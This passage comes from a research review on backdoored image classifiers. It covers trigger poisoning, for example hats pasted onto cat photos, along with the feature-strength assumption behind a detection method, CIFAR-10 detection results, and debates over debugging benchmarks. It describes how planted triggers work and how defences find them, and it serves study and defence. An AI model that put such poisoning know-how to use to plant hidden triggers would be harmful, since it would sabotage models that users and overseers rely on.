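They divided this difference by its standard error to get a z-score and applied the method to a vision transformer trained on satellite photographs. For military facilities, the error rate changed sharply between 8 and 9 o'clock (z = −14.3) and in a band of longitudes (z = −15.5). Scores this large can't come from trying many time windows and picking the most extreme.

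However, the method assumes that the properties are independent. Imaging satellites often pass over at a fixed local time, so if the hours are in universal time, they partly depend on longitude, and the two findings may reflect the same effect. The method also counts all mistakes, whereas a backdoor has a particular target class. Nobody has yet checked whether models with high scores set off more false alarms, although that concern was the reason for developing the measure.

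### The case for treating triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can separate backdoors from natural features without making assumptions. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels alone. A network trained on these images was then more likely to predict "cat" when a photograph of something else contained a hat. But a natural dataset could also contain many cats in hats, so the images alone can't show whether someone tampered with them.

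Their second example involves no tampering. In a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet data, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can change the classification to "tennis ball". An attacker could use the ball exactly like a planted trigger.

Every defence must therefore assume something about triggers or about clean data. Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, for example, and Activation Clustering that triggered images look different inside the network. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score that models give to the training label of images with this feature, when exactly $k$ other images with it are in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

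$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If $p$ training images contain the trigger $\phi_p$, and each model trains on a random share $\alpha$ of the data, the assumption is that for some $\delta>0$

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p)\;\ge\; s_\phi(\alpha p)+\delta$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that appears in $p$ images. The motivation is that a successful backdoor takes $g$ from a low value without poisoned images to a high value with all of them. Somewhere in between, $g$ must rise steeply.

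In one of eight CIFAR-10 experiments, however, it didn't rise steeply at $\alpha p$. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models per experiment on random halves of the data and used them to estimate how each training image affected the others. They then checked whether the estimated strength identified the poisoned images. The AUROC was at least 97% in seven experiments but only 61% in the eighth, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of that training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding one more made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 99%.

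This check uses the true list of poisoned images, so it can't rule out a stronger feature that nobody thought of. A search that didn't use the list is better evidence. It looked for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, and its scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC between 74% and 96%. In all eight experiments, removing the highest-scoring images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images, from between 11% and 76% to 83–85%.

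The assumption suits these CIFAR-10 backdoors, but it probably fails for many natural-feature triggers. The fork backdoor was weak, and some ordinary feature that appears in as many ImageNet photographs may well be stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that the stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to favour the planted one. But a benchmark would still count detecting the stronger feature as a mistake.

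Whether that is fair depends on what the tool is for. The origin of a trigger matters when screening models for sabotage, because the user needs to know what an attacker did. Someone debugging a network wants to know what makes it fail, so finding an unplanted trigger is as useful as finding a planted one. Casper and colleagues built their benchmark for debugging, and they compare the fork trigger to the way any ImageNet network learns to connect forks with food. Two entrants in their 2024 competition subtracted the results for a clean network. With that method, there is a stronger case for treating the planted trigger as the right answer, because the question is then what the poisoning changed.

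### Whether planted flaws are too easy

Poisoning gives a network hundreds of examples of the same false rule, while accidental flaws may depend on weaker or messier patterns. Casper and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They cite Khaddaj and colleagues for the view that planted links tend to be strong and warn that finding them may be much easier than real debugging.

They reply that the benchmark gives one kind of evidence about a tool and isn't a sufficient measure of its value. On this view, passing the basic check is weak evidence that a tool can solve harder problems, but a tool that can't find an obvious planted flaw probably won't find a subtle accidental one. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about failure, because the multiple-choice format or the particular 12 triggers might make a tool do badly.

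The objection applies most clearly to patches and least to the weaker, more varied natural features. But strong triggers aren't always easy to find. No tool recovered the style triggers, which were about as strong as the patches.

Accidental links can be strong. Tao and colleagues' unplanted patches worked 88% of the time on average, though a person might not be able to describe these pixel patterns. TrojAI's unplanted patches were weaker, perhaps because of the adversarial training and the simulated weather.

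Class-specific triggers are probably closer to accidental flaws that depend on a combination of features, such as a football pitch on a military base. They are realistic in this way only if the tool has to find the source class itself, which the ImageNet benchmark didn't require.

Nobody has measured how much the strength of the link between a planted trigger and its target class affects these tests. A benchmark builder could plant the same smiley in otherwise identical networks at several poisoning rates and see at what attack success rate people stop recognising it.
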